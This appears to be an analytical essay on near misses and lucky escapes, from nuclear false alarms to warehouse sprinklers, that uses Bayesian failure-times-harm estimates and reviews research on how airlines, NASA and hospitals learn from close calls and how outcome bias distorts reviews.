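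Pelopidas and Richard Ned Lebow then did something like a variation test on the Cuban crisis. In *Facing Nuclear War*, Lebow et al. (2023) used counterfactual analysis, which works through how events could have gone differently, and found that the risks of unintended and runaway escalation were higher than people generally assume. The method is the right one for the question, though its results depend on which alternatives the historian considers plausible. Pelopidas contributed to all of these works, so they don't independently confirm each other.

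A later paper from Chatham House (2022) acknowledges that what counts as a nuclear near miss is much debated, and examines how decisions could have gone differently. It compares Petrov's alarm, the NATO exercise Able Archer of November 1983, and the Norwegian rocket, partly to see how the political climate affected each. That climate is one of the most important incidental facts. A strange rocket over the Norwegian Sea in 1995, after the Cold War had ended, was less dangerous than the same rocket would have been in the autumn of 1983.

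Both sides have a point, and the points are compatible. Who was on duty does seem to have decided how far the 1983 alarm travelled, which is what Lewis and colleagues mean by luck, but a different officer would not necessarily have started a war. The remaining disagreement is partly about probability, which archival evidence cannot fully settle, and partly about classification. Tertrais and Lewis both credit human judgement. Tertrais counts it among the reasons the world was safe, while Lewis and her colleagues ask how long anyone can rely on it and whether it holds in every country with nuclear weapons.

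### Is improvisation a safeguard?

The same disagreement divides people who study industrial safety. Barrier analysis is a family of methods that list the measures between a hazard and the harm it could cause. The strictest versions count a measure only if it can stop the harm, works independently of whatever caused the problem, and can be checked beforehand. An operator can count if she has an alarm, a written response procedure, training and enough time. An improvised rescue can't, because nobody could have listed it beforehand, so a barrier analyst would attribute Freund's discovery to luck.

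Resilience engineering, associated with Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, starts from the observation that written procedures never cover everything and that complex work usually goes well because people keep adjusting what they do. On this view, people's ability to improvise is as much a part of the system as its valves are, and calling it luck ignores the main reason accidents are rare.

One argument for this view is that organisations can make improvisation more likely to succeed by hiring experienced people, letting them practise on unusual problems, and giving them time and permission to stop. If a trained crew saves a ship and most crews with the same training would have saved it too, the rescue passes the variation test, and it would be strange to call it chance.

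The barrier analyst replies that people credit improvisation too easily after the fact. They call an improvised response skill if it works and operator error if it fails. Lewis and colleagues remark that Petrov's report could look negligent, because he was not sure it was correct. If the missiles had been real, a board of inquiry would have condemned the decision that made him famous. Outcome bias makes a workforce seem more resourceful than it is, because failed improvisations are classed as errors. Managers who trust in that resourcefulness may then let a designed safeguard lapse.

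Investigators can separate the effects of safeguards from those of chance in a particular case. In January 2009 an airliner lost both engines after take-off from New York, and the crew landed it on the Hudson River with all 155 people on board surviving. The US National Transportation Safety Board credited the pilots' decisions and teamwork and the cabin crew's performance. It also credited the nearby rescue boats and the luck that this aircraft carried rafts for long flights over water, which its route did not require. Training can reproduce much of what the crew did, but an airline that wanted to rely on rafts would have to require them.

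Petrov is harder to classify. He was an assigned person, so he was a safeguard by the definition used here, and the false alarm challenged him. But he prevented harm by breaking the rule that defined his job. If the Soviet military had wanted officers to question the computer, it could have chosen scientists for the post and told them to use their judgement. Petrov, who was on duty that night, was a scientist, but his orders were not to use his judgement.

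A workable rule is to ask what the organisation had done beforehand to make that kind of rescue likely. The more it had done, the more the rescue counts as a safeguard. If it had done nothing, or had forbidden that kind of action, the reviewer should record a lucky escape, however skilled the rescuer was, and then consider whether to make such rescues part of someone's job.

### What a reviewer can still establish

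Most of these cases fall between harm stopped purely by a safeguard and harm stopped purely by chance. The cause is a matter of degree because harm can follow in many variations of an event or only a few, and nobody can list and count them all. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether Goldsboro was mostly a success or mostly luck.

They could still agree on a good deal, because physical evidence and logs can often establish which safeguards the hazard reached and which of those worked. At Goldsboro, investigators examined components in the laboratory and determined the state of each switch in both bombs. They could also establish whether one event had defeated several safeguards at once, which matters more than the number of safeguards.

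Reviewers can also name the incidental facts that helped and say how easily each could have been different. If they write "the street was empty because it was dawn on a Sunday", someone can check that against next month's work schedule. A claim such as "the discoverer happened to be running timing tests" can be checked too. Reviewers can then ask whether anyone is responsible for keeping each fact true, a question that usually has a definite answer.

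When both a safeguard and chance seem to have prevented harm, labelling the event only "safeguard worked" or "lucky escape" loses information. The description "the switch held, although a hard enough impact can turn it to armed" is longer, but it identifies a weakness that an engineer can address.

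## What a single escape shows about the risk

Once a reviewer has worked out what stopped the harm, she can estimate how likely harm is next time. In Feynman's game of Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin before each shot, a safe first shot doesn't change the risk, which is still one in six. If the player doesn't know how many bullets the gun holds, and thinks every number from none to six equally likely, his chance of dying on the first shot is a half. A safe shot rules out a full gun and makes a nearly full one less likely, so his chance of dying on the second falls to 5 in 18, or 28 per cent, which is still too high to justify another shot. Likewise, a near miss can change a reviewer's estimate of the risk only if she was unsure of it beforehand.

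### The chance of harm as *f* times *h*

Let *f* be the probability that a safeguard fails when a hazard challenges it, and *h* the probability that harm follows if it fails. The probability of harm per challenge is *f* × *h*.

As an invented example, suppose that the sprinklers in a warehouse fail in one fire out of ten, and that a fire they fail to put out injures somebody one time in five. A fire can then end in three ways:

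| How the fire ends | Probability |
|---|---|
| The sprinklers work | 0.90 |
| The sprinklers fail and nobody is hurt (a lucky escape) | 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 |
| The sprinklers fail and somebody is hurt | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 |

The value of *h* depends on incidental facts, such as the time of day and the number of people in the building. One way to estimate it is to imagine the same fire on other days, as in the variation test.

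### One fire, three possible reports

In practice nobody knows *f* exactly, so statisticians describe a belief about it with a probability distribution. The beta distribution is convenient because updating it only takes counting. A reviewer whose belief about *f* is Beta(1, 9) reasons as if she had seen one failure and nine successes, so her estimate of *f* is 1/10. After each challenge she adds one to the first number if the safeguard failed, or to the second if it worked. Assuming for now that she knows *h* is 0.20, her estimate of the risk starts at 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020.

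Then a fire starts, and the sprinklers put it out. Her belief becomes Beta(1, 10), her estimate of *f* falls to 1/11, or 0.091, and the risk falls to 0.091 × 0.20 = 0.018.

If instead the sprinklers failed and the building happened to be empty, her belief becomes Beta(2, 9). Her estimate of *f* rises to 2/11, or 0.182, and the risk nearly doubles to 0.036 after one harmless fire.

Now suppose that the report says only "no harm". She has to allow for both possibilities. Of every 98 harmless fires, she expects the sprinklers to have worked in 90 and failed in eight, so the chance that they worked is 0.918 and the chance that they failed is 0.082. Her new estimate is the average of the two results, weighted by those chances:

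0.918 × 0.0182 + 0.082 × 0.0364 = 0.0197.

Her calculation is correct given what she knows. The report should reassure her slightly, since the sprinklers worked in most harmless fires. But if this fire was one of the eight, the facts at the warehouse support an estimate almost twice as high, and she has moved hers slightly in the wrong direction.

An injury would also have raised her estimate to 0.036. She already knows *h*, how often a failure hurts somebody, so she can learn from the fire only whether the sprinklers failed, and they failed in either case. As long as *h* is known, a lucky escape should change the risk estimate as much as an accident would.

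Investigators often cannot be sure whether the safeguard worked, but they can still average the two risk estimates, weighting each by how likely it is to apply. If the evidence leaves an even chance that the sprinklers failed, the estimate is halfway between 0.018 and 0.036, or 0.027. The estimated risk goes up whenever investigators put the chance that the sprinklers failed above 0.10, the reviewer's original estimate of *f*. So even a suspected failure can justify more caution than before.

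A single failure raises the estimate much more when the safeguard has a short record than when it has a long one. A reviewer who had seen 10 failures in 100 fires would also start with an *f* of 0.10, but one more failure would raise it only to 11/101, and the risk to about 0.022.

### What a record of "no harm" hides

A risk of 0.02 per fire could mean that the sprinklers fail in 10% of fires (*f* = 0.10) and 20% of those failures injure somebody (*h* = 0.20). It could also mean that the sprinklers fail only one time in 50 but every failure injures somebody, or that they never work and people are usually safe because the building is almost empty. Counting injuries cannot distinguish between these cases, even though the first warehouse might benefit from better maintenance and the third has no working sprinklers.

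The same ambiguity appears in *Preprocessing and Capability–Risk Coupling in an Event-Synchronized Dual-Frontend Speech Sensor System*, which concerns a machine that turns spoken commands into motion and should reject dangerous ones. The machine may stay still because it rejected a command, or because it lost part of the audio and the command never reached the rejection stage. The paper calls the second case "accidental safety" and shows algebraically that a low rate of dangerous movements is compatible with many combinations of rejected and lost commands. By the definitions used here, a lost command never challenged the safeguard.

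Sometimes, though, knowing that no harm occurred provides nearly all the useful information. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) estimated the probability that a spacecraft would explode as it re-entered the atmosphere. Five craft had re-entered without exploding. Combining this record with prior opinion lowered the estimate to 0.10, with a 95 per cent range from 0.02 to 0.25. The uncertainty grew because the five safe re-entries did not fit the prior opinion very well. Aircraft with cameras had tracked the first re-entry at considerable cost, but the analysis found that such detailed observation would add little to the risk estimate.

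This is because, in the model of the explosion, any one of several causes is enough to set it off. If nothing exploded, none of the causes occurred, so in effect *h* is 1 and a lucky escape is impossible. In the warehouse, an injury requires both a sprinkler failure and a person in the wrong place, so it is worth spending some money to find out why no one was hurt. If the model of the spacecraft is wrong and one of the causes can occur without an explosion, the cameras might have recorded it.

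### When an escape should be reassuring

Now suppose the reviewer knows *f* but is unsure about *h*, the reverse of the earlier case. Years of tests have shown that this type of sprinkler fails one time in ten, but the warehouse stores a new kind of battery, and nobody knows how often an uncontrolled fire there would hurt people. Her belief about *h* is Beta(1, 4), as if she had seen one injury in five such fires, so her estimate of *h* is again 0.20 and the risk again starts at 0.020.

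The sprinklers fail and nobody gets hurt. She learns nothing about *f*, which she already knew, but the escape changes her belief about *h* to Beta(1, 5). Her estimate of *h* falls to 1/6, or 0.167. The risk falls to 0.10 × 0.167 = 0.017, so a manager is right to feel safer after such an escape.

If she is unsure about both *f* and *h*, with the same starting beliefs, the escape raises her estimate of *f* to 0.182 and lowers her estimate of *h* to 0.167, so the risk becomes 0.182 × 0.167 = 0.030. The escape is still bad news, though less so than when she knew *h*.

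| What the reviewer is unsure about | Risk before | Risk after a lucky escape |
|---|---|---|
| Only how often the safeguard fails (*f*) | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| Only how often failures cause harm (*h*) | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| Both | 0.020 | 0.030 |

The general rule is that a lucky escape raises the risk if it raises the estimate of *f* by a larger factor than it lowers the estimate of *h*. Both factors depend on how unsure the reviewer was. If *s* stands for the standard deviation of her belief, which measures its spread, the factors are

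new *f* / old *f* = 1 + (*s*_f / *f*)²

new *h* / old *h* = 1 − *s*_h² / (*h*(1 − *h*)).

With the numbers above, the two factors are 1.82 and 0.83. Their product is 1.52, and 1.52 × 0.020 gives the 0.030 in the table. The formulas hold for any beliefs about *f* and *h*, not only beta distributions, as long as learning one would not change the reviewer's beliefs about the other.

Where safeguards fail rarely, people have usually seen few failures, so their uncertainty about *f* is large compared with *f*. This makes the first factor large, which is why an escape so often ought to worry people. An escape is most reassuring to a reviewer who thinks that a failure either always causes harm or never does. One harmless failure rules out "always", so her estimate of the risk drops to zero. Hardly any real hazard is that simple, but someone who believes this about a particular machine can reasonably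 conclude from a single escape that its failures are harmless.

The proviso can matter, because a badly run site may have both unreliable sprinklers and blocked fire exits. Suppose that half of all warehouses are well run, with an *f* of 0.05 and an *h* of 0.10, and half are badly run, with an *f* of 0.15 and an *h* of 0.30. The risk for a warehouse of unknown type is 0.025. After a lucky escape, the chance that it is badly run rises from 50 to 70 per cent, and the risk rises to 0.033. That is an increase of about a third, whereas the rule for unrelated probabilities would give about a sixth.

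### A long run of escapes

Shuttle managers had many harmless flights to think about. Suppose that the reviewer is unsure about both probabilities, and that the safeguard fails every single time without hurting anyone:

| Lucky escapes in a row | Estimate of *f* | Estimate of *h* | Risk per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
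| 10 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.028 |
| 35 | 0.80 | 0.025 | 0.020 |

The reviewer's estimate of the risk rises for the first five escapes and then begins to fall, because by then she knows that the safeguard is poor, and each further escape mostly shows that failures are less harmful than she feared. Her estimate returns to its starting level only after 35 escapes in a row, so the first escape is not a reason for reassurance, although a longer run would be.

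The same calculation works for the shuttle's seal record, with erosion on 11 of 15 flights and no losses, if hot gas reaching a ring counts as a failure of the putty. From the same starting beliefs, the estimates would be 0.48 for *f*, 0.0625 for *h*, and 0.030 for the risk per flight. The starting beliefs are invented, so these figures don't estimate the shuttle's real risk, but they show how both sides could find support in one record. The managers could correctly say that eroded rings had mostly held, and the engineers that gas was reaching the rings far more often than anybody had expected.

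This assumes that *h* will be the same next time. A nurse who has often broken the rules on gloves and gowns without falling ill has decent evidence that a lapse seldom leads to infection with the usual germs, but her record is poor evidence about the risk from the first Ebola patient on her ward. Likewise, the eroded O-rings on earlier shuttle flights were evidence about *h* only in weather milder than at Challenger's launch.

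### Good news or bad news?

Safety engineers call a near miss or a hidden fault that could have led to an accident an *accident precursor*. In *The analysis of accident precursors and near misses* (1990), Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh examined whether precursors are good or bad news. On the *f* times *h* model, an escape is usually both, and the balance depends on what the reviewer was unsure about beforehand. The same escape can therefore correctly make one person more worried and another less. A safety officer who knows from industry figures how often such failures kill people should be more worried. A technician who knows how often the part fails, but has never heard of anyone being hurt by it, should be less worried. If they disagree about whether to feel relieved, they probably won't settle it until they compare what each already knew.

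Precursors are useful because they are more common than accidents. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, note that precursor data can help to estimate accident rates accurately when accidents are scarce. They tested several proposed formulas for this on simulated data to see which were fit for practical use. Any such method is weakest in its starting belief, as the warehouse shows. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) treats the starting belief as uncertain too, which gives more consistent results than the ordinary method, according to the paper. It demonstrates the approach on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster.

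Nuclear engineers largely avoid learning *h* from how events turn out. They have detailed models of each plant, and they use them to calculate how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already gone wrong. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) separates two types of precursor. In one, something actually happens that could start an accident, such as a small leak of cooling water, and the score is simply the probability of core damage from that point. In the other, equipment was out of order for a while but nothing challenged it, and the score is the increase in the probability of core damage over that period:

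ΔCDP = CCDP − CDP₀.

Here CDP₀ is the probability of core damage in normal conditions and CCDP is the probability given the fault. If a broken backup generator raised the probability from 2 in a million to 50 in a million over a month (these figures are invented), the score for that month would be 48 in a million, even if the generator was never needed. The analysts give credit for human intervention and recovery when the event report explicitly mentions them.

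*The fair reward problem* (2019) treats a near miss as closer when the conditional probability of an accident is higher. A harmless ending does not reduce the score, which protects the analysis from outcome bias, but the score is only as accurate as the model. If the model greatly exaggerates *h*, a long run of harmless failures ought to correct it, and engineers who ignored the endings completely would never discover the error.

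Lees (1982) suggested that most hazards at industrial plants have a "warning structure", meaning that several near misses will probably come before the worst accident, and that engineers can calculate this probability. On the simple model it depends only on *h*, the chance that a failure causes injury. If *h* is 0.20, an average of four harmless failures come before the first injury. If *h* is 0.90, the first failure causes injury nine times in ten. A policy of waiting for near misses and learning from them therefore suits the first hazard but not the second. Even when a hazard does give warnings, the low *h* that produces so many near misses also makes each one look unimportant.

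### Getting more than one observation from one event

The calculations above treat a fire as a single data point, either "failed" or "worked". March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, asked how organisations interpret history from infrequent events. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) draws on this work when it advises the aviation industry to treat unusual events as "detailed stories rather than single data points" and to bring together interpretations from people with different expertise and backgrounds.

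In the *f* times *h* model, the details of an escape can be more informative than its outcome alone. The empty warehouse on the night of the fire is one observation about *h*. But if the reviewer spends an afternoon looking up the shift records, she may find that people work there for 60 of the 168 hours in a week. That gives her a far better estimate of how often somebody would be inside during a fire than 20 further escapes would have. A fire engineer might also notice in the file that the pump was slow to start, which is evidence about *f* even in fires where the sprinklers work.

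More interpretations also mean more disagreement. March and colleagues looked at how organisations balance agreeing on an interpretation against getting it right, and they concede that the methods they observed don't guarantee agreement or valid knowledge. Several people who study one event still have only one event to learn from. If five experts all infer from it that the building is usually empty at night, their agreement is not further evidence unless one of them has looked at the shift records.

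Some public records include how an escape came about. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics publishes counts of near midair collisions in graded categories. "Critical" covers cases in which chance, rather than a pilot's action, prevented the collision. A second category covers cases that would probably have ended in a collision if neither pilot had acted, a third covers cases in which a collision was improbable whatever the pilots did, and a fourth covers events that nobody could classify. An analyst could use these grades almost directly in the model. But the definitions mix cause with distance, because a gap of less than 100 feet also counts as critical. If two aircraft miss by 90 feet because a pilot swerved, the case belongs in the second category by cause and in "critical" by distance.

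### The accidents missing from the file

An escape should lower *h* only if the reviewer would have seen the harm had it happened, and many reviewers would not have. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential NASA-run scheme to which American pilots and air traffic controllers can report dangerous events. The system excludes accidents and any event that caused injury or damage, so every aircraft in its files escaped harm, however dangerous the situation was.

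Suppose that an industry keeps a similar file, which in this invented case also records every challenge that a safeguard handled. It contains 900 successes and 80 lucky escapes. Very different industries could have produced it:

| Challenges | Safeguard worked | Lucky escapes | Accidents (not in the file) | *f* | *h* | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 900 | 80 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 80 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
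| 1,700 | 900 | 80 | 720 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

A reviewer who forgets that accidents are missing from the reports sees 80 failures and no harm. Starting from Beta(1, 4), she lowers her estimate of *h* to 1/85 and puts the risk at about 0.001 per challenge. If she works in the industry in the middle row, that is a twentieth of the true risk. More reports of the same kind would make her more confident but no more accurate. She needs either the number of accidents from another source or the total number of challenges, which would show her how many accidents are missing. AI incident reports often lack such counts too.

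Aviation has accident records to compare with near misses, because crashes are public and investigators study them in detail. According to Tamuz, analysts at the reporting system routinely search its files after a crash for near accidents under similar conditions. This can reveal a cause that one crash would not, but it has a selection problem too. If analysts find a dozen earlier reports of crews confused by the same cockpit display, the display may have caused the crash, or it may be in half the fleet and confuse crews on many flights that end safely. To tell, they would have to compare aircraft that crashed with aircraft that did not. For a hazard like nuclear war, there may be nobody left to record the accident.

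The number of reports is also a poor guide to *f*. Pilots who report a possible violation receive limited immunity from penalties, and some send in a few bare facts apparently just to get it, while others write at length about dangers they gain nothing by reporting. Tamuz warns that because reporting is voluntary, changes in the number of reports are not reliable signs of changes in safety. *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (2004) points out that researchers know rather little about when and why people decide to report an incident, or which parts of it they are willing to describe.

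Reports from survivors can show that a safeguard is failing. Analysts at the reporting system noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, although they were following at the prescribed distance. The reports could not show how often pilots in that position fail to recover, because those who crashed were not included. But they did show that the prescribed distance did not reliably protect pilots who kept to it. The warning did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, and nobody took corrective action until after several accidents that investigators attributed to wake turbulence.

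## When organisations learn from lucky escapes, and what helps them

The warning about Boeing 757s did not reach the officials who could have acted on it. For an organisation to learn from a lucky escape, somebody must recognise the event as a near miss and report it, somebody must then work out what went wrong, and somebody with the authority to make changes must make them. Tinsley attributes some failures to learn to dysfunctional leadership and others to more basic psychology. Researchers have studied most of these steps in real organisations, but usually one at a time, and success at one step does not guarantee that anything became safer.

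### Airlines and obvious danger

The last step, whether safety improved, is the hardest to measure. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, tried to measure it for US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They studied near misses because so few people now die on American airlines (0.003 per 100 million passengers) that accidents provide little to learn from. They defined near misses as events that only good luck kept from being worse, which makes them lucky escapes.

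They used a fixed-effects Poisson regression, which suits counts of rare events such as accidents per airline per year. The fixed effects give each airline its own baseline, so the analysis compares an airline with itself at other times. Otherwise an airline that flies old aircraft into bad weather would look like a slow learner just because it always has more trouble than its rivals.

Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. Madsen, in Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, says that airlines learn from a near miss when it belongs to a recognised category that people know has caused accidents before. According to Newswise, an aircraft rolling on the runway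 when it should be standing still is an example of a type of near miss that had not yet caused an accident.

The airlines have a reasonable defence, because nobody can investigate everything, and a type of event that has happened thousands of times without an accident probably has a low chance of harm (*h*). But a type of event that has happened only ten times, or so far only in good conditions, may also never have caused an accident. Before Challenger, no leaking seal had destroyed a shuttle, so the eroded O-rings would not have met Madsen's second condition.

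Madsen and colleagues give the example of Southwest Flight 1455. On 5 March 2000, its pilots made a steep, fast "slam dunk" approach to a runway at Burbank, California, that is short for a Boeing 737. The aircraft went through a 14-foot metal blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Such approaches had worked before. Investigators concluded that the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway under otherwise identical conditions. Earlier pilots who landed this way without trouble may therefore have been safe partly because of the runway's length, but nobody had a reason to look into this after a safe landing.

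An airline that has just had an accident has probably been unlucky, so its record would tend to improve even if it changed nothing. This could explain part of the improvement after an airline's own accidents, but it can't easily explain improvement after another airline's. The failure to improve after undramatic near misses is harder to interpret. If airlines record these less consistently than frightening ones, which seems likely, any learning from them would be hard to detect.

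Whatever its size, the gap exists among airlines, which Madsen said pay more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, The Daily Universe, 2016).

### Anomaly reports at NASA

An airline can't learn from a near miss that its staff took for a normal flight. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016), by Robin Dillon, Peter Madsen and colleagues, examines the recognition of near misses using NASA's records of anomalies, or unexpected behaviour in flight. The records cover uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014).

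Staff reported more near misses when the organisation emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency. They also reported more when a project had higher stakes. The effect of each factor depended on the level of the other.

A rise in reports could have more than one cause, though. Suppose a space centre receives 20 reports one year and 40 the next (these numbers are invented). It may have had 200 near misses both years, with staff reporting 10 per cent of them and then 20 per cent, or staff may have reported 10 per cent throughout while the number of near misses doubled. An important mission may also carry more instruments and have more engineers watching, who would find more anomalies even if their attitudes were the same. The effect of emphasis on safety is also hard to isolate, because that emphasis rose and fell over periods of years and anything else that changed at the same time could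 be responsible.

In the follow-up laboratory experiments, the researchers controlled the events that people judged. Both an emphasis on safety and higher stakes made people more likely to tell a near miss from a success. This doesn't prove that better recognition produced the extra reports at NASA, but it makes that explanation more plausible than the records alone do.

Madsen began studying NASA's attitude to safety after the shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003. Foam had struck the shuttle during launch, as it had on at least seven earlier flights that ended safely. BYU News reports that Columbia launched in a period when NASA staff were reporting few near misses, and the accident board wrote that "Safety lost out" among NASA's conflicting goals. The story is consistent with the statistics, but the board knew how the flight had ended, and outcome bias can affect judgements of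 organisations as well as individuals.

Managers may be able to help people learn from near misses through what they emphasise. In *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) ran three studies with MBA students and with NASA managers and contractors. Both groups examined near misses more critically after subtle prompts that promoted accountability, a sense of the project's significance or caution about risk.

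This is the cheapest of the remedies, which makes it attractive but is also a reason for caution. Many well-known effects of subtle prompts in psychology have failed to replicate. A prompt that works during a study may also lose its effect over months of ordinary work, especially if the manager who sends out the safety message then rewards people for meeting the launch date. Madsen told BYU News that employees are very good at noticing what their managers really value.

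### Pilots who answer to a supervisor

Recognising a near miss does not yet provide a lesson. Suppose a pilot almost lands on the wrong runway. Afterwards she might think:

- "We could have hit the aircraft that was waiting there."
- "The controller should have warned me."
- "If I had checked the compass heading, I would have noticed."

The first thought is the vulnerable reading, which Tinsley and colleagues found makes people more careful, but the pilot can't learn from it what to be careful about. She can learn that from the third thought, which psychologists call an upward, self-focused counterfactual because she imagines how events would have gone better if she had acted differently.

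Morris and Moore (2000), in *The Lessons We (Don't) Learn*, proposed that people learn from near accidents mainly by thinking about how they themselves could have acted to get a better outcome, and that being accountable to superiors in an organisation makes such thoughts less likely. They analysed the thoughts and lessons in reports that experienced pilots had filed with NASA after real dangerous incidents. They also ran an experiment in which college students flew a simulator under randomly assigned conditions of accountability. Both studies supported the proposal.

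Each study makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. Pilots who answer to an employer may learn as much as anyone but write more guardedly, and the reports alone could not show whether this was happening. In the simulator study, random assignment means that accountability itself probably caused the difference, but the students risked neither a crash nor a career. Writing down a lesson also does not mean that someone will fly differently.

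Self-critical lessons can also be too narrow. A pilot who decides to read the instrument more carefully next time may never mention that it is easy to misread. If no pilot reports the problem, the airline is unlikely to replace the instrument.

Accountability seems to help in one set of studies and hurt in the other. The NASA managers and contractors, who became more critical, were reading about near misses on projects, while Morris and Moore's pilots were looking at their own conduct, with a superior who might hold it against them. The same pressure could plausibly make people more critical of others and more defensive about themselves, although no single experiment here compared the two.

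### Speaking up in a radiation department

In radiation oncology departments, which treat cancer with radiation, a mistake in a treatment plan can reach a patient before anyone notices. A team including Olivia Jung and Palak Kundu surveyed 78 staff in one such department, 61 per cent of those they approached. Like the hurricane researchers, the team defined a near miss as "harm averted due to chance".

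The staff read five scenarios about a patient with a pacemaker, a device that radiation can damage. The scenarios ranged from ordinary care to harm to the patient, with three increasingly close near misses in between: harm "could have happened", a "fortuitous catch" prevented it, or it "almost happened". The staff rated each event as a success or a failure and said on a seven-point scale how willing they would be to report it.

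The survey also measured *psychological safety*, the belief that it is safe to take risks with other people, for example by admitting a mistake or contradicting a senior colleague. This table gives the odds ratio for each scenario, which is the factor by which the odds of greater willingness to report rose as psychological safety rose:

| Scenario | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care | No significant effect | |
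| "Could have happened" | No significant effect | |
| "Fortuitous catch" | 1.60 | 1.10 to 2.33 |
| "Almost happened" | 1.60 | 1.07 to 2.37 |
| Harm | 1.96 | 1.19 to 3.23 |

An odds ratio of 1.60 would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 62 per cent. Staff were also more willing to report a near miss if they saw it as a failure, as the NASA study would lead us to expect.

The researchers concluded that psychological safety matters more as an event comes closer to harm. Their figures rise from 1.60 to 1.96, but the ranges overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that people who feel safe to speak are more willing to report events that hurt or nearly hurt someone. The researchers did not detect the same link for less dramatic events.

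Airlines, too, improved after near misses that looked dangerous but not after those that didn't. As with the warehouse sprinklers, closeness to harm is a poor guide to whether a safeguard works, though people naturally respond to it.

### What the same staff actually reported

People who say they would report an event may not do so. *Psychological Safety and Use of Incident Reporting Systems* (2023) examined submitted reports in what appears to be the same department. Staff could report incidents, near misses and suggestions from any office computer. A committee with members from every profession met weekly to review the reports, and assigned someone to investigate each problem and propose a solution.

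In 2018 the system received 203 submissions. The researchers excluded 74 anonymous ones and 24 from the quality committee's leaders, which left 105 from 37 people. They compared these with psychological safety scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

The professions that felt least safe made the most reports per person. Radiation therapists had the lowest average score for how safe they felt, 3.56, and averaged 1.35 reports each. Physicists and dosimetrists (who plan the doses) also scored low, and averaged 1.78. Attending physicians had the highest score, 5.68, and physicians as a group reported least.

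Interviews with 24 staff suggest that physicians who noticed a problem went straight to the person concerned or to the manager. Nurses and therapists who felt that nobody listened to them in person used the reporting system because a written report obliged the committee to discuss the problem. Writing a report also felt less exposed than standing in front of colleagues and explaining what had gone wrong.

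These results are compatible with the survey, because psychological safety could make individuals more willing to report even if the system mainly attracts people who have no better way to be heard. Therapists and physicists may also see more errors because they work closest to the treatment machines and plans. The study covers one department, and its 74 anonymous reports could have come from anyone.

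A physician's quick word with the chief therapist may fix today's problem, but it leaves no record to show anyone that the same thing has happened before. Fixing the immediate trouble without asking what caused it is called *first-order problem solving*. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* describes a hospital where nurses preferred this kind of fix and most did not report near misses, although they were required to. The hospital's system recorded 22 near misses in all of 2020.

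### Reviewers who read the ending last

Even when staff recognise and report a near miss, the reviewer can still judge it by its outcome, as the experiments on outcome bias would predict, and training does not seem to prevent this. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports an experiment with 62 doctors at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands who supervise trainee general practitioners. They scored trainees' reasoning in six ambiguous cases from 1 to 10, where 5 or less is insufficient. The versions of each case differed only in the last sentence, which told how the patient fared.

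Supervisors gave an average score of 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. For a borderline trainee, one point could easily separate a pass from a fail. The outcome affected the scores even though most of the supervisors' written feedback dealt with the reasoning process and they had read the rest of the case first. Reading the case before the outcome is evidently not enough if reviewers give the score after they learn the outcome.

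### Comparing cases side by side

One natural remedy is to show the reviewer several cases at once. Seeing a careful decision that ended badly next to a careless one that ended well ought to make the role of luck obvious. Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) expected this to work. In five experiments reported in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, participants judged a person with fair intentions but a bad result, a person with selfish intentions but a good result, or both together.

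Comparing two people made outcome bias worse. Participants who saw both people gave more weight to results than participants who saw only one. Those who saw one paid more attention to intentions when they rewarded or punished people and when they judged who was worth dealing with again. In another experiment, participants who recommended how to divide funds among investment managers were also less biased when they assessed the managers separately.

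Comparing people side by side has helped with a different bias. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, Geen and Bazerman (2016) found that evaluators who considered candidates together focused more on individual performance, and less on gender stereotypes, than evaluators who considered them one at a time. A plausible explanation for both findings is that comparison draws attention to whatever is easy to compare. Candidates' performance is easy to compare and relevant to hiring, but results, which are just as easy to compare, mislead when luck decided them.

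What the reviewer compares may also matter. The two versions that Baron and Hershey gave their students differed only by luck. The cases in the 2016 experiments differed in both intentions and results, and participants seem to have given too much weight to results, the more visible difference. A safety board that compares this month's incidents with each other is in a similar position to those participants. It would do better to compare each incident with an imagined version that ended differently, although none of these studies tested that remedy.

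Researchers later accused one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other studies, which she denies. The other three authors state on Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors record who collected the data for joint papers, that she did not help collect data for any of these experiments. A replication by another team would be more reassuring than their own account.

### Judging before the result is known

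Sezer and colleagues found that participants who compared two people overcame the bias when the researchers drew attention to those people's intentions before revealing the results. This supports the advice to judge a decision before learning how it turned out, but only indirectly, because participants still knew the results when they gave their final judgement.

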